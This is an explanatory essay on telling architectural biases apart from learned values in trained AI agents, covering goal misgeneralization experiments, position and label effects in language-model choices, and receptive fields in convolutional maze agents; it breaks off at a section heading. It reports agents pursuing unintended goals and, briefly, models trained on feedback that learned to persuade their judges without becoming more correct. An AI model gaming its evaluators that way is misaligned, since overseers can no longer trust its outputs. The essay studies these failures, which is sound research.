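# Telling Architectural Biases from Learned Values in Trained AI Agents

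## How an architecture can look like a preference

Agents trained with reward often develop consistent tendencies that the reward did not encourage. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in computer-generated mazes, rewarding it only for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then placed it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. Training had not covered that choice, yet over 102 trials the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, leaving aside cases where the red line lay in its path. This looks like a preference for yellow things, and may be one, but the same behaviour could come from the way the network receives colour, the order of its training tasks or luck. Controlled experiments are needed to tell these causes apart.

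### Agents, rewards and language models

An agent, in machine learning, is a program that acts on an environment, observes what follows and acts again. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a choice of action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the weights. A reward is a number that scores what the agent has just done. Training by reinforcement means letting the agent act, recording the rewards and adjusting the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy π that maximizes the expected sum of rewards:

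V_π(s₀) = E[ Σ_t R(s_t, a_t) | s₀ ]

Here s_t is the state of the environment at step t, a_t is the action and R is the reward function. In training, the sum covers only the situations that the agent meets. Two policies that act the same way in those situations get the same score, no matter how differently they would act in others.

Developers first train a language model without any reward, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. They may then train it further with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that in this setting the model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. In the simplest set-up that Murphy describes, the model receives a single reward at the end of the whole answer. The reward may come from an automatic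 check of a mathematical result, or from a second model fitted to human judgements of which answer is better. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the original model. A side effect of this penalty is that if the model picked up a leaning from its text, and the reward neither encourages nor discourages it, this stage of training will do little to remove it.

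Developers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The harness writes the prompts, passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is done. Because it writes the prompts, it also sets the order and labels of any options given to the model.

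### What convolution, attention and tokenizers make easy

A convolution, the standard building block of networks that process images, is a small grid of weights, such as three by three, that the network slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds the results. The output is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the weights. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with a fully connected layer, in which every input can influence every output through its own weight. A convolution combines only neighbouring pixels and applies the same weights everywhere. This makes a short diagonal edge easy to detect, and a detector that works in one corner of the image works in the others. Relating two objects at opposite ends of the image is harder, because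 the signal must pass through several layers before any one unit receives information about both.

An attention layer works on a sequence, usually of tokens, and represents each token by a list of numbers, a vector. From each vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form:

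Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Dividing the scores by the square root of d_k, the length of the key vectors, keeps them from growing too large. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so a token with a score of zero still contributes. A single attention layer can connect two words at opposite ends of a long text. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists attention as equivariant over permutations, which means that shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore add information about position to the vectors so that the model can use word order. In models that generate text, they also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that each token can draw only on itself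 and the tokens before it. Every token in a prompt can therefore draw on the first one, but only the last can draw on the last. Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of these attention layers alternating with small fully connected networks.

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A widely used method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token and rarer words as several. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of "highest", which splits into "high" and "est". The network receives only the numbers, so it has to learn about spelling indirectly, from how tokens occur together. It can produce a common word in one prediction but needs several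 for a rare word, whose probability is the product of the probabilities at each step.

### Working definitions

An apparent preference is a regular tendency to choose one thing over another, whatever the cause. The maze agent has an apparent preference for yellow gems over red lines. A learned value is narrower. It is a disposition, acquired in training, to bring about a certain outcome, and it persists when only the presentation of the options changes. Suppose a model always picks the first of two answers. If it still picks the first one after someone swaps them, it has an apparent preference for the first position but no learned value attached to either answer.

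This is a working definition of a learned value, and some researchers would define it differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats misaligned goals as internally represented, so what happens inside the network matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ask only whether a model's behaviour amounts to performing some task well, and they explicitly require no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. The working definition also relies on behaviour, but under controlled changes. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which changes affect only presentation. Moving the gem to another corner of the maze clearly does. Repainting it red changes only the presentation if the outcome in question is reaching gems, but it changes the outcome if the agent is seeking yellow things.

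Architecture means everything that designers fix before training: the layers, their connections and the encoding of the input, including the tokenizer. The tokenizer is a borderline case because its merges come from the statistics of a body of text. A bias that enters through it originates in data, but still counts as architectural because the tokenizer is fixed before the network is trained.

Inductive bias is a wider term than architecture. It covers whatever makes a learner settle on one solution rather than another when the training data allow both. The usage goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who showed in 1980 that a learner without any such bias can do no better than memorize its examples (*Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) gives the example of fitting a high-order polynomial, f(x) = Σ_j w_j x^j,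 to points that lie on a straight line. Many settings of the coefficients w_j pass through every point, so the points alone do not require a straight fit. Adding a penalty Σ_j γ^j w_j² with γ greater than 1, which weighs more heavily on higher powers, makes the fit come out straight.

Wilson calls this sort of bias soft, because the curve can still bend to fit the data, and contrasts it with the hard restriction that a convolution imposes. In practice, though, sampling artefacts keep convolutional networks from treating all positions uniformly. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which have no such restriction built in, can treat positions more uniformly after training than convolutional networks do. Measuring what a network does is therefore more reliable than inferring it from the network's design.

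Features are reward-equivalent if they predict reward equally well in training, so the reward doesn't favor following one over the other. "Yellow" and "diagonal line" were reward-equivalent in the maze because every rewarded object was a yellow diagonal line. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the same situation, when it involves whole goals, "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

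### Goal misgeneralization

That outcome has been known as goal misgeneralization since 2022. In new situations, the agent competently pursues a goal that earned reward in training but was not the intended one. Langosco and colleagues first circulated their paper using the term "objective robustness failure", then adopted the present term, which Rohin Shah had proposed, for the version they published in 2022. That year, Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning.

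The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues found a similar case in a language model that received no reward for the task. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions with exactly two unknown variables. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" In all ten dialogues, the correct response had included asking the user a question before giving the answer.

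In these cases, unlike in a plain breakdown, the agent remains competent. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it still followed, navigating well but collecting penalties. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck, and they do not count that failure as goal misgeneralization.

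Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction. They take a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did, and compute its average probability under agents that pursue various rewards, p_agt(τ), and under "devices", policies without a goal, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization requires both low reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy was an agent when it headed for the goal's old location, and a probability of about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

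Neither paper's definition of goal misgeneralization refers to a cause, so an agent that heads for the yellow gem because of how an image encodes colour can qualify as fully as one with a rich concept of yellow things. The term is still in standard use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents it as one route to misaligned AI, alongside goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is a poor proxy for what they intend.

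### Where an apparent preference can come from

There are at least six candidates: the reward, the training data, the order of training, the architecture, the optimizer and chance.

Reward is the first explanation to consider, since an agent may do what earned it reward, though the result can still surprise its designers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which systems trained on feedback became better at persuading the people who judged their answers, but the answers were not correct more often.

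Training data can create a leaning that reward did not shape. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grid worlds where a key served no purpose. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and the rate was 67.3% in a layout with two paths, one of which held a key. The paper conjectures that the model had absorbed a common association between keys and progress in games. In reinforcement learning, the range of situations covered in training can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

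The order of training also matters, though perhaps not by much. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 convolutional agents to seek an object of a given colour and shape in mazes, then trained 96 of them on a second object. After the second stage, the agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first goal, even where the second goal lacked them. When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences significantly. Yet Brown and Young's model for predicting preferences from training history did nearly as well when it ignored the order of the stages. They conclude that order explains a relatively small part of the variation.

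Architecture influences what a network learns by making some features easier to compute than others, or by determining which features reach the network at all. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can also influence what is learned, because it may reach one solution sooner than another that fits equally well. Battaglia and colleagues say that optimization algorithms also constrain what a network learns, and *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) adds the starting weights, the choice of loss function and the decision when to stop training. Separating these influences takes experiments that vary one at a time. Brown and Young used only one architecture and one training algorithm, so we cannot tell from their data how much each contributed.

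Chance enters through the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights, and it also combines with the other sources. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the yellow-line experiment in simplified form with over 1,000 agents and traced the preference to the colour channel each agent used to detect its target, which could change with the seed. The image encoding determined which channels were available and chance affected which one an agent used, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause.

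### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

An agent's choices usually fit several explanations. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, it might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separated the two explanations by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "move right". But its critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different proxies for the coin, although both were trained on the same levels and rewards.

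Consistent choices are also of little help in telling a learned value from an architectural bias, because an inductive bias that makes some features count for more than others would be enough to produce them. Brown and Young tested their agents on pairs drawn from 24 objects, most of which had never earned the agent being tested any reward. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the data, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The training objective did not require this consistency.

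Knowing the cause of a preference helps predict what an agent will do next. A preference that comes from narrow training data should weaken as the data widen; in CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If it comes from the input encoding, it should return when someone retrains the same design on the same task, and shift when they change the encoding. If it comes from the random seed, retraining may produce an agent with different preferences, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model may not hold for its successor.

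The distinction matters more for correction, because some remedies backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a separate, biased model of reward. Improving the environment model would normally help the agent generalize, but here it would make the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal. Other remedies change the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that agents can misgeneralize under approximate maximization of average reward, but not under an objective that minimizes the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable result. In grid-world tests, methods based on the second objective were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. Retraining of this kind is a large undertaking, and if a model merely favours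 whichever option comes first, shuffling the options might be enough.

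## Measuring the choice and asking what the reward explains

Shuffling the options helps only if position drives the choice, which the experimenter can measure in four steps. First, they build test cases in which features that occurred together in training occur separately. Second, they write down what the best policy under the reward would do, and check whether the suspected feature changes expected reward at all. Third, they vary content, position and label independently. Fourth, they fit a model with a separate term for each.

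### Separating features that training kept together

Offering the maze agent a yellow gem and a red line separated colour from shape, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the same kind of ambiguous choice. But a single pair shows only which feature influences the choice more, not how much more, or whether the agent is also drawn to gems themselves.

For a fuller test, Brown and Young crossed four colours with six shapes, including a colour and two shapes that had never earned any agent a reward. They put every pair of the resulting 24 objects into mazes, 276 pairs in all, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Without the second figure, a report could say that an agent "chose the first object 67% of the time" when it had reached that object in 10 episodes, the other in 5 and neither in 85,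 which would suggest a clear preference on very little evidence.

In text, the features that vary together are usually an option's label and its position, because option A is almost always listed first. If a study always letters its options in order, its results can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the position, however many questions it includes.

### What the best policy would do

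The second step is a calculation. In Brown and Young's training mazes, reaching the goal object pays +1, every other move costs 0.1, and the extra objects that serve as distractors change nothing. An agent that reaches the goal on its nth move therefore collects

1 − 0.1(n − 1)

and the best policy takes the shortest path. This is enough to sort some leanings. If the agent favours the shorter of two routes to the goal, the reward explains it, because each move saved is worth 0.1. (Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, can favour near things too.) If it walks three squares out of its way to touch a distractor and three squares back, it loses 0.6, so the habit must have another source. And if it heads for a red cross rather than a blue ring when neither was ever its goal, the reward gives no answer, because training never posed that choice.

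More generally, the experimenter takes two policies that differ only in whether they follow the suspected feature and compares their expected reward over the training situations. Test situations are left out because they never affected the weights. If the difference is zero, the feature and its rival are reward-equivalent. The reward may then explain why the agent pursues something that resembles the goal, but not why it settled on this feature. However, this calculation compares only finished policies. A feature that is easier to detect could earn a half-trained agent more reward early on and be learned for that reason, even though both finished policies earn the same expected reward.

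Outsiders can't do this calculation for commercial language models because they don't have the reward, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had to argue more loosely in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 models choose between two tasks or two questions and then start on their choice. Some preferences fit what developers are known to train for. The models favoured questions that allowed a very helpful answer and avoided questions whose answers could do harm. Other preferences were harder to match to known training goals. Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones the researchers had derived by working backwards from what models write when free to write anything, and real-estate work ranked near the bottom.

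Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. This is a much weaker result than a computed difference of zero, because it depends on which explanations the researchers could think of and does not rule out that the preferences came from the models' pretraining text.

### The swap test

The simplest way to vary position is the swap test, which repeats a choice with the options exchanged. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee in 90% of trials when tea comes first and in 30% when tea comes second. Effects on choice add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the alternative. The two results become

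ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85

Let c be the effect of the content, tea rather than coffee, and p the effect of coming first rather than second. Then c + p = 2.20 and c − p = −0.85. Half the sum gives c = 0.675, and half the difference gives p = 1.52. Converting c back into a probability gives a 66% preference for tea, or about two to one. Position has more than twice the effect of the drink.

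The raw average of the two results is 60%, which is too low. Percentages have a ceiling, so a strong position effect pulls the average towards 50%. If another model had the same taste for tea but a position term of 3, it would pick tea 97.5% of the time when it came first and 9% when it came second, an average of 53%. Comparing the raw averages would wrongly suggest that the first model likes tea more.

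Position bias can distort measured preferences in real data. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five language models chose between a description by a person and one by a model, with each pair shown in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded position, the models picked the same position in both orders on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. On raw shares, Llama 3.1 70B seemed to dislike its own product descriptions, choosing them 19.5 percentage points less often than the other models that judged them did. But Llama picked the same position in both orders on 72% of these items, against an average of 26% for the other models. Among items where a model picked the same text in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the others did.

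Excluding items where position determined the answer is a rough remedy, because it discards the closest choices. Żatuchin recommends recording the position on every trial and modelling its effect.

The swap above has a gap. If the list always runs "A, B", exchanging the drinks leaves the letter A in first place, and p contains the label effect as well as the position effect. Separating them takes two more layouts, in which the letters run backwards. With l for the effect of carrying the letter A rather than B, the log-odds of choosing tea should be:

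| First line | Second line | Log-odds of tea |
|---|---|---|
| A: tea | B: coffee | c + p + l |
| A: coffee | B: tea | c − p − l |
| B: tea | A: coffee | c + p − l |
| B: coffee | A: tea | c − p + l |

The average of all four is c. There are four measurements for three unknowns, so one check is possible. The first two rows should have the same sum as the last two. If the sums differ, the effects are not simply additive and the content term needs more careful treatment.

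Each extra layout requires more queries. Twelve options can be arranged in about 479 million orders, which is too many to run. Rotating the options so that each appears once in every position takes only twelve orders. In its review of the methods, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison, at equal cost, between asking repeatedly in one order and spreading the questions over different orders. Spreading them raised agreement slightly, from 60.9% to 62.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 55.6% to 58.7% with ChatGPT. *GYROval* also reports that telling a model its options are in random order does not remove the bias.

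### Giving each effect its own term

With more options than two, the algebra gives way to a fitted model. The usual choice is the conditional logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s for human decisions. It gives option j the probability

P(j) = exp(α_label(j) + γ_position(j) + δ_content(j)) / Σ_k exp(α_label(k) + γ_position(k) + δ_content(k))

α is the effect of the label, γ that of the position and δ that of the content, and the sum runs over all the options. Fitting means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences matter, since adding the same amount to every δ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The design must also vary label and position independently. If A always comes first, the fit can't separate the two effects, because any amount can be moved from A's α to the first position's γ without changing the predictions.

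A language model's output already has this form. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the network gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is mathematically the same as adding random noise from a particular distribution to each score and choosing the highest, as McFadden's model assumes. Economists have to infer the scores from human choices, but researchers can read them directly in a single pass from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If a hosted model returns only text, they must ask the same question many times and count the answers.

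Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, in both layouts. For seven open-weight models, they counted how often the model chose the same slot both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were equal under the model's own fitted preferences. An additive effect would be expected to produce this pattern because it can change close choices but leaves clear ones alone, so testing a model only on easy choices would miss it.

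The position term varied between sets of questions, however. For Qwen 3 8B it was +0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs, favouring the first option, and −0.97 on another. Measuring the term on one kind of question and subtracting it from results on another may therefore increase the error. Letting models reason before they answered made the term larger in three of the four models that Buchanan and Foster tried this on, and in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63.

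When every choice is between two things, analysts often reduce the content terms to one score per item:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. In reinforcement learning, a chooser that fits it is called Boltzmann-rational. Elo ratings in chess are the same scores on another scale, where one unit of log-odds equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Wang and colleagues report their results in Elo points after fitting a separate term for position. In their data, a high chance that an honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's rating by 310 points, or about 1.8 in log-odds. Such a question would be chosen over an otherwise equal question at the reference level about one time in seven.

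The formula requires strict consistency across pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). The standard check is to fit the scores on some of the pairs and use them to predict the others, and Brown and Young's agents mostly passed it.

### Why a coherent ranking does not prove values

*Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model to language models' choices between states of the world. The fit was better for larger models. Under the heading "Emergent Value Systems", the paper concludes from this that large models develop coherent preferences.

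The finding about coherence is sound, but inferring values from it requires more evidence, because an inductive bias can also produce consistent choices. A program that always picks the country with the shorter name has no values about countries, but its ranking would contain no cycles and its scores would predict its choice in every new pair.

Buchanan and Foster found both coherent choices and bias in the same models. Once the researchers corrected for position, the models ranked portfolios consistently in 86% to 100% of the triples tested. But when both options were the same portfolio, most models still favored one of them. Gemma 4 31B ranked 97% of triples consistently, yet put nearly all its probability on one of two identical options. In every model, adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two to some degree.

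Another test is whether the ranking affects what a model does beyond choosing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used seven models' choices to score and rank outcomes, such as the number of lives saved in various countries. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome each piece was for preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

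The models had room to do better, since a plain appeal for effort produced the preferred text in 76.8% of comparisons. A harmful outcome also made the work worse, so the null result is not due to an insensitive test. It shows that a ranking from forced choices may not carry over to other behaviour, though a disposition to bring about an outcome ought to show up in more than one kind of behaviour. This does not mean that the models value nothing, because an outcome could matter to a model's choices without affecting its prose.

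The single ranking may itself be an artefact of averaging. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models for judgements on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented the options in both orders, used four wordings, and replaced fixed labels with random identifiers. Preferences still formed cycles, even within a single wording and order. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman to the athlete. No single set of scores with independent noise can produce that pattern.

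A mixture of several rankings, with the model drawing on one of them at each choice, often predicted new answers better. This need not contradict the 94.4%, because one score per item can predict which side wins more often without getting all the probabilities right. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had such orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

### ShelfSight: a shelf that moves everything separately

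*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) is the most thorough application of the third and fourth steps so far. It examines whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could stand in for customers in market research. If such a model picks the top-left product, labelled A, the reason may be the product, its position or its label. The paper's benchmark, ShelfSight, consists of computer-generated pictures of shelves in which these three can vary separately.

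Each picture shows twelve products of one category, such as soft drinks, on four shelves with three places each. The products rotate through twelve arrangements that form a Latin square, moving one place along each time so that each product occupies every place exactly once. This separates the effect of a product from the effect of its position. Each product also has a letter from A to L. The letters run in reading order, in reverse or at random, which separates the effect of the letter from that of position. The prompt tells the model it is a shopper looking for, say, a soft drink, and asks for one letter. Kim and colleagues then fitted the conditional logit above.

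They tested two small open models and three hosted ones: Qwen3.8-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The hosted models could read the shelves, so misreading doesn't explain the results that follow. They found the letter of a named product in 93% to 94% of cases and did about as well on the bottom shelf as on the top. When the prompt described a need that only one product met, they chose that product 90% to 96% of the time.

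All three models favoured the letter A. Compared with an average letter in the same position, A multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by 2.3 in Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 in GPT-6 Luna, though the GPT-6 Luna figure is uncertain (95% interval about 5 to 22). When the labels ran from M to X instead, M gained far less than A had, so the advantage comes mostly from the letter A itself rather than from being the first label in the set.

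The models also favoured the top shelf. To find out whether this meant the shelf or the top of the picture, Kim and colleagues turned the image upside down, mirrored it and rotated it by a quarter, keeping the letters upright each time. Upside down, the physical top shelf lies at the bottom of the image. They fitted the upright and upside-down pictures separately, and then fitted one model to four views together, with separate terms for height in the image and for the physical shelf. In log-odds, the results were:

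| Model | Top over bottom shelf, upright | Top over bottom shelf, upside down | Top of the image, four views | Physical top shelf, four views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | +0.66 | −0.66 | +0.86 | +0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +1.18 | −1.26 | +1.28 | −0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.68 | −0.15 | +0.55 | +0.34 |

For the first two models, almost all of the advantage comes from the image, while for GPT-6 Luna it comes from both the image and the shelf. People choosing from photographs of shelves favoured the top shelf over the bottom by about 0.11, a difference that was not statistically significant in the original study.

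Content-free controls remove the products. In one, every pack is the same blank grey box, so any remaining preference must come from the letters and positions. The effect of the letter A in Qwen3.8-Flash was 2.58 on blank packs and 0.84 on pictures of products, and in GPT-6 Luna it was 4.86 and 2.17. If the effects were purely additive, the letter's effect would be the same in both conditions. The letter seems to matter more when the model has nothing else to go on, so a correction based on blank packs would remove too much.

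The correction worked better when the effects were estimated on images that more closely matched the test photographs. Kim and colleagues took 62 photographs of real shelves, labelled up to twelve products in each, and made copies with the labelled products painted grey. An even choice would give the first letter a 9.0% share, but Qwen3.8-Flash gave it 45.3% on the greyed-out copies. Subtracting effects estimated on the artificial shelves lowered this to 31.5%, and subtracting effects estimated on greyed-out copies of other photographs lowered it to 13.9%. On the original photographs, the same correction lowered the share from 37.3% to 10.0%.

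The correction itself is a subtraction. For each option it takes the logarithm of the model's probability and removes the estimated label and position effects:

û_j = log P(j) − α_label(j) − γ_position(j)

To check whether what is left after the correction reflects the products, Kim and colleagues compared it with preferences estimated from other pictures of the same category. With twelve answers per shelf, the rank correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 0.44 to 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna. It stayed at 0.56 for Qwen3.8-Flash, although the correction identified the favourite product more often. The gains are modest. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no valid answers on the blank shelves and few on the photographs, so the results for both exclude it.

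In the two small open models, the options' letter labels and positions accounted for almost all of the choices. Adding the products to the fitted model hardly improved its predictions, so a market researcher could learn little about product preferences from these models' answers.

### What the correction removes and what it can't explain

The subtraction removes the average effect of label and place for one model and one type of image. It may not work for another type, since GPT-6 Luna favoured the upper shelves in the artificial pictures but the lower part of the real photographs. It also corrects only the analyst's estimate, not the agent's behaviour. An agent built on the same model will still favour the letter A unless its harness reorders and relabels the options, and a product's position in a listing can already affect what a shopping agent buys.

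The remaining product effects are not necessarily learned values either. They stayed largely stable when Kim and colleagues changed the camera angle, the letters or the wording of the prompt, as the working definition requires. But they correlated at only 0.56 to 0.60 with the preferences that the same models showed when the shelf was presented as a written list. That counts against a learned value only if the look of the pack is part of the presentation rather than part of the product. The models' apparent indifference to price needs similar caution, because it depended on the role described in the prompt. The hosted models showed no clear response to price until the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, and then all three responded strongly.

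ShelfSight cannot show what causes the label and position effects, because it varies what the models see but not their design or training. When the four shelves arrived as separate images in random order, Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured whichever came first by 1.43 in log-odds, and Qwen3.8-Flash did so by about 0.4. This suggests that input order matters, at least in those two models. The reason could be their architecture, or training data that put the important things first. The preference for A could likewise reflect how often that letter is the answer in the training text.

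## Distance and locality in convolutional agents

Tracing a bias to a network's design is easier with images than with text, because a convolution's specification determines how far it reaches. A convolutional network combines nearby pixels in earlier layers than distant ones, so an agent built this way might favour near objects whatever its reward. Researchers have looked for this effect most closely in a maze-solving agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese. The agent seemed to respond to its straight-line distance from the cheese, though nothing in its reward encouraged this. Closer inspection has weakened that evidence, and nobody has shown that convolution is the cause.

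### How far a convolution reaches

Each output of a 3 by 3 filter depends on nine pixels, so a change two pixels from the centre does not affect it. In a second 3 by 3 layer, each output depends on nine outputs of the first, which together cover a 5 by 5 patch of the image. This patch is called the output's receptive field. Each further layer widens it by two pixels, so ten layers give a receptive field 21 pixels wide.

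Pooling makes the field grow faster. A max-pooling layer moves a small window across the grid two units at a time and keeps the largest value in each window, which halves the grid's width and height. Neighbouring units then stand for places twice as far apart in the image, so every later filter reaches twice as far. If j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units and k is the width of a filter or window, each layer widens the field of view r to

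r + (k − 1) × j

and a pooling layer then doubles j.

The cheese agent uses a network design called IMPALA, which processes a 64 by 64 pixel image in three blocks. Each block has a convolution, a pooling layer and four more convolutions, for 15 convolutions in all. In the standard design, the filters and pooling windows are 3 by 3. After the first block, the field of view is 21 pixels wide. In the second block, the first convolution and the pooling layer add 4 pixels each and the other four convolutions add 8 each, for a total of 61. In the third, the first convolution and the pooling layer add 8 each and the other four convolutions add 16 each, for a total of 141. The largest mazes are 25 squares wide, so each square in them is about 2.56 pixels wide.

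| Point in the network | Grid of units | Field of view in pixels | Field of view in maze squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first block | 32 × 32 | 21 | 8 |
| Middle of second block | 16 × 16 | 45 | 18 |
| End of second block | 16 × 16 | 61 | 24 |
| End of third block | 8 × 8 | 141 | 55 |

A unit in one corner needs a receptive field 127 pixels wide to reach the opposite corner, because the field extends equally in all directions. Units at the end of the third block have wider fields than that, so each can respond to every pixel. A fully connected layer then combines all the positions. Locality therefore cannot prevent this agent from responding to cheese at the far end of the maze.

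A convolutional architecture could make nearby things count for more. The forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) points out that information in its network travels only a short way per layer, and that no layer connects all positions until the very end. A pixel at the edge of a field of view also has fewer routes to the output than one at the centre. With two 3 by 3 layers, the central pixel has nine routes and a corner pixel has one.

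The same counting gives a rough figure for the whole network if we assume that all weights are equal and pooling takes averages. Each layer would then add (2/3)j² to the variance of the influence along each axis. The total after the third block is 252, a standard deviation of about 16 pixels. Roughly two thirds of the influence along each axis would come from within 16 pixels (six maze squares) of the centre, although the receptive field is 141 pixels wide. Training can change this because it changes the weights.

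Path length is also harder to compute than straight-line distance. Counting the steps to the cheese requires tracing the corridors, and a long, winding corridor may require more layers than the network has. Straight-line distance depends only on the positions of the agent and the cheese, so a convolutional network might use it as a substitute for path length.

Weight sharing limits the network's information about position, because a filter with the same weights everywhere responds identically to cheese at the top right and cheese at the bottom left. Padding provides some positional information, because the network fills in zeros where a filter overhangs the image. For example, a 3×3 filter of ones applied to an image in which every pixel is 1 gives 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. After a second such layer, the corner has 25 and the interior 81, and the units one step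 in from the edge now differ from the interior too. Each layer extends the effect of the edge further inwards.

The fully connected layer encodes position more directly, since it has separate weights for each place in the 8 by 8 grid, so the network can learn to head for the top right. But the convolutions don't favour that corner over the other three, so a preference for it must come from elsewhere, most obviously the training data.

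### The cheese mazes

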